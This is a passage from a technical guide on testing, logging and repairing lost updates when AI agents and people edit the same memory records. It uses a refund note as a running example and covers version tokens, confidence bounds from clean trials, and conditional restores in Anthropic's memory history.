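For the refund note, with six edits an hour and a gap of 50 milliseconds, the fault appears about once in 12,000 writes. An agent would have to run about 36,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At five minutes per task, one agent would need 125 days of continuous work to find a fault that a test with a forced pause finds in one trial.

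Forced pauses test only the orders of events that somebody chose. *REINS* (2026) describes a way to search for other orders in multithreaded programs. An AI agent proposes an order that might cause a fault, a scheduler makes the program follow it, and the agent revises its proposal after seeing the result. The method found six previously unknown bugs in real projects, and developers have confirmed three.

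A timed test of a knowledge base should use edit rates from the records' history and let the agents draft for as long as they normally do. Speeding up the edits produces more collisions per hour, but it also inflates the refusal rate.

### Four measures

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits lost | Edits missing from the final text, unless a person approved the removal | Trials in which a person made an edit |
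| Needless refusals | Refusals after a change that didn't affect the agent's edit | Writes that met only such changes |
| Writes abandoned | Valid edits that the agent neither saved nor left for a person to review | Tasks that called for an edit |
| Writes without a condition | Accepted updates and deletions with no version token, and creations that could replace an existing record | All accepted writes |

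The first and last should be zero. The other two depend on how busy the records are, so the team has to decide how much repeated or missing work it will accept. The team needs all four because improving one can hide a failure in another. For example, if agents give up after every refusal, no human edits are lost but the gift-card line never reaches the note.

Counting writes sent without a version condition also helps in production, because it reveals a missing check before anyone loses an edit. On a note that other people edit once a day, a five-minute task with no version check erases an edit only about once in 290 runs, but the missing condition is visible in the log from the first write.

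This count doesn't include writes that use fresh tokens, since those writes carry a condition. To find them, the runtime has to compare the token it sent with the one that came with the text the agent read.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a system loses a person's edit with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution of

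(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 1%. At a true rate of 1%, only about one series of 300 trials in twenty would be clean.

The approximation works for more than about 30 trials. If one of the 300 trials loses an edit, the limit rises to about 1.6%. However, a loss under a forced pause usually has an identifiable cause, so it is better to fix that cause and restart the count.

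The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. Suppose the 300 trials cover five write routes and four kinds of edit, with 15 trials of each combination:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| All 300 | 1% |
| The 60 through one route | 5% |
| The 15 for one route and one kind of edit | 18% |

The 1% applies to that mixture. If deletions through the mounted directory lose an edit one time in ten, 15 trials will miss the fault about a fifth of the time. A team that expects most of its traffic through one route should run 300 trials on that route alone.

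Repeating an identical scripted write 300 times proves little more than running it once, because the program will probably do the same thing every time. The trials have to vary as real tasks do, with different notes, instructions, edits and timing. S-Bus's stress test found zero corrupted writes, but that result likewise covers only the kinds of conflict in the test.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends that when a trial reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. The first question matters for Khan's search of recorded agent runs, which found no write based on an outdated read in 600 runs. That puts the rate below 0.61%, by a slightly stricter formula than 3/n. But agents read and changed shared state in a way that could produce the fault in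 only a small share of those runs, so the result is almost no evidence about how often the fault occurs when agents share a refund note.

The forced-pause bound also applies only to tasks during which somebody edits the record. If a person edits during 8% of tasks, as on a note with one edit an hour, and fewer than 1% of those collisions lose an edit, then fewer than 0.08% of all tasks lose one.

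### What to log for each write

A lost update leaves two successful writes in an ordinary log. To recognise it later, an investigator needs to know which version each writer started from. The runtime should record:

- the record's identifier and path, and the route of the write
- the person or agent run that made it
- the version whose text the writer used, and when the writer read it
- the version token in the request, if there was one
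- the response, and the new version if the store accepted the write
- the other records the agent had read, with their versions.

For the refund note, the log might contain these entries:

| Time | Writer | Version read | Token sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Person | 7 | 7 | Saved as version 8 |
| 10:05 | Agent, run 52 | 7 | 8 | Saved as version 9 |

Version 9 replaced version 8, but its author had read only version 7. With a counter that goes up by one at each save, a single query finds every such write:

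`SELECT * FROM write_log WHERE status = 'saved' AND version_read <> new_version - 1`

With content hashes, the program compares the hash of the text the writer read with the hash of the version that the write replaced.

A match is worth checking, but it doesn't prove that an edit was lost. A tool that fetches the latest text and adds one line to it will match if the log records the version the model read instead of the one the tool edited. Comparing versions 7, 8 and 9 shows whether an edit was lost. If a line went from 30 to 14 and back to 30, the agent probably undid the person's edit.

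Outdated reads of other records need more judgement because they don't always affect an agent's decision. Khan reran agents with the current value where it had originally been missing. A reviewer assessing the document changed its decision in all 43 cases, while an editor writing its own definition changed its decision in none of 100. A team with many alerts can start with those about agents that assess or approve other work.

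The log should include refused writes, because a store's version history usually contains only successful changes. Without records of refused writes, nobody can count needless refusals or abandoned edits.

### Finding a lost edit in Anthropic's history

According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each entry in a memory's history records one change and the user, agent session, API key or service account that made it. An investigator can therefore see that a user saved "14 days" and a session then saved "30 days", but needs a separate record to see which version the session had read.

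The runtime can keep that record itself for writes through the API. Anthropic's API returns a `memory_version_id` with each update, and the runtime can store it beside the version the agent read. A write through the mounted directory doesn't return an ID, but the session's event stream includes the agent's file reads and writes. If the agent last read the file at 10:00, a user saved a version at 10:02 and the session saved another at 10:05, the agent probably overwrote text it hadn't seen. In a self-hosted sandbox, the investigator also has to allow for the sync delay.

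An update that changes nothing doesn't create a version. If two agents both write "refund 881: claimed", the history shows one claim, and only a log of requests shows the second.

Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days from when it was written, not from when it was replaced, and keeps the recent versions of a live memory for longer. The guide doesn't specify how many versions count as recent. Suppose a person saved "14 days" on 1 September and an agent overwrote it on 5 November. The old text is already more than 30 days old, so it survives only while it counts as recent, and a few more edits could remove it.

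Deletion is even riskier, because the exception covers only live memories. If an agent deletes a note that nobody has edited for two months, the last version may already be past its retention period. A team that needs a reliable history should export versions every day and check the log for suspicious writes at least as often. Deleting the whole store also deletes its history, whereas archiving it makes it read-only.

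### Restoring an edit without erasing another

Anthropic has no restore command. To roll back, a program retrieves the old version and writes its text to the memory as an ordinary update. That update can cause a lost update of its own. Suppose the team discovers the missing refund period a week later, when the history looks like this:

| Version | Writer | Refund period | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
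| 8 | Person | 14 days | |
| 9 | Agent | 30 days | Adds the gift-card line |
| 10 | Person | 30 days | Adds "Sale items are not refundable." |

Restoring version 8 would bring back the 14-day refund period but delete the gift-card line and the rule on sale items. Once somebody has confirmed that 14 days is still the policy, the repair should start from version 10 and change only the refund period.

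The repair also has to be conditional, because people may go on editing while an administrator works on it:

| Time | Event | Without a hash | With the hash of version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Administrator reads version 10 and prepares the repair | | |
| 14:02 | Person adds a rule on shipping costs | Saved as version 11 | Saved as version 11 |
| 14:03 | Administrator sends the repaired text | Accepted, and the shipping rule disappears | Refused with a 409 |

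The hash must come from the current version that the administrator read, not from the old version in the history. If the administrator sent version 8's hash, the store would refuse the repair even if nobody else had changed the note. After the refusal, the administrator has to redo the repair on version 11, because resending the same text with a new hash would repeat the fresh-token error.

A program can restore a deleted note by creating the memory again with the text from the version before the deletion, since the deletion's own entry contains no text. Anthropic doesn't allow a new memory to be created at a path already in use, so restoring the note can't overwrite a replacement written since the deletion. If there is a replacement, a person should compare the two texts and add whatever is missing from it through a conditional update.

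Repairing the note doesn't correct what agents did with the wrong version. The runtime's record of reads lists every run that fetched version 9 or 10, so the team can check those runs for customers who were promised 30 days.
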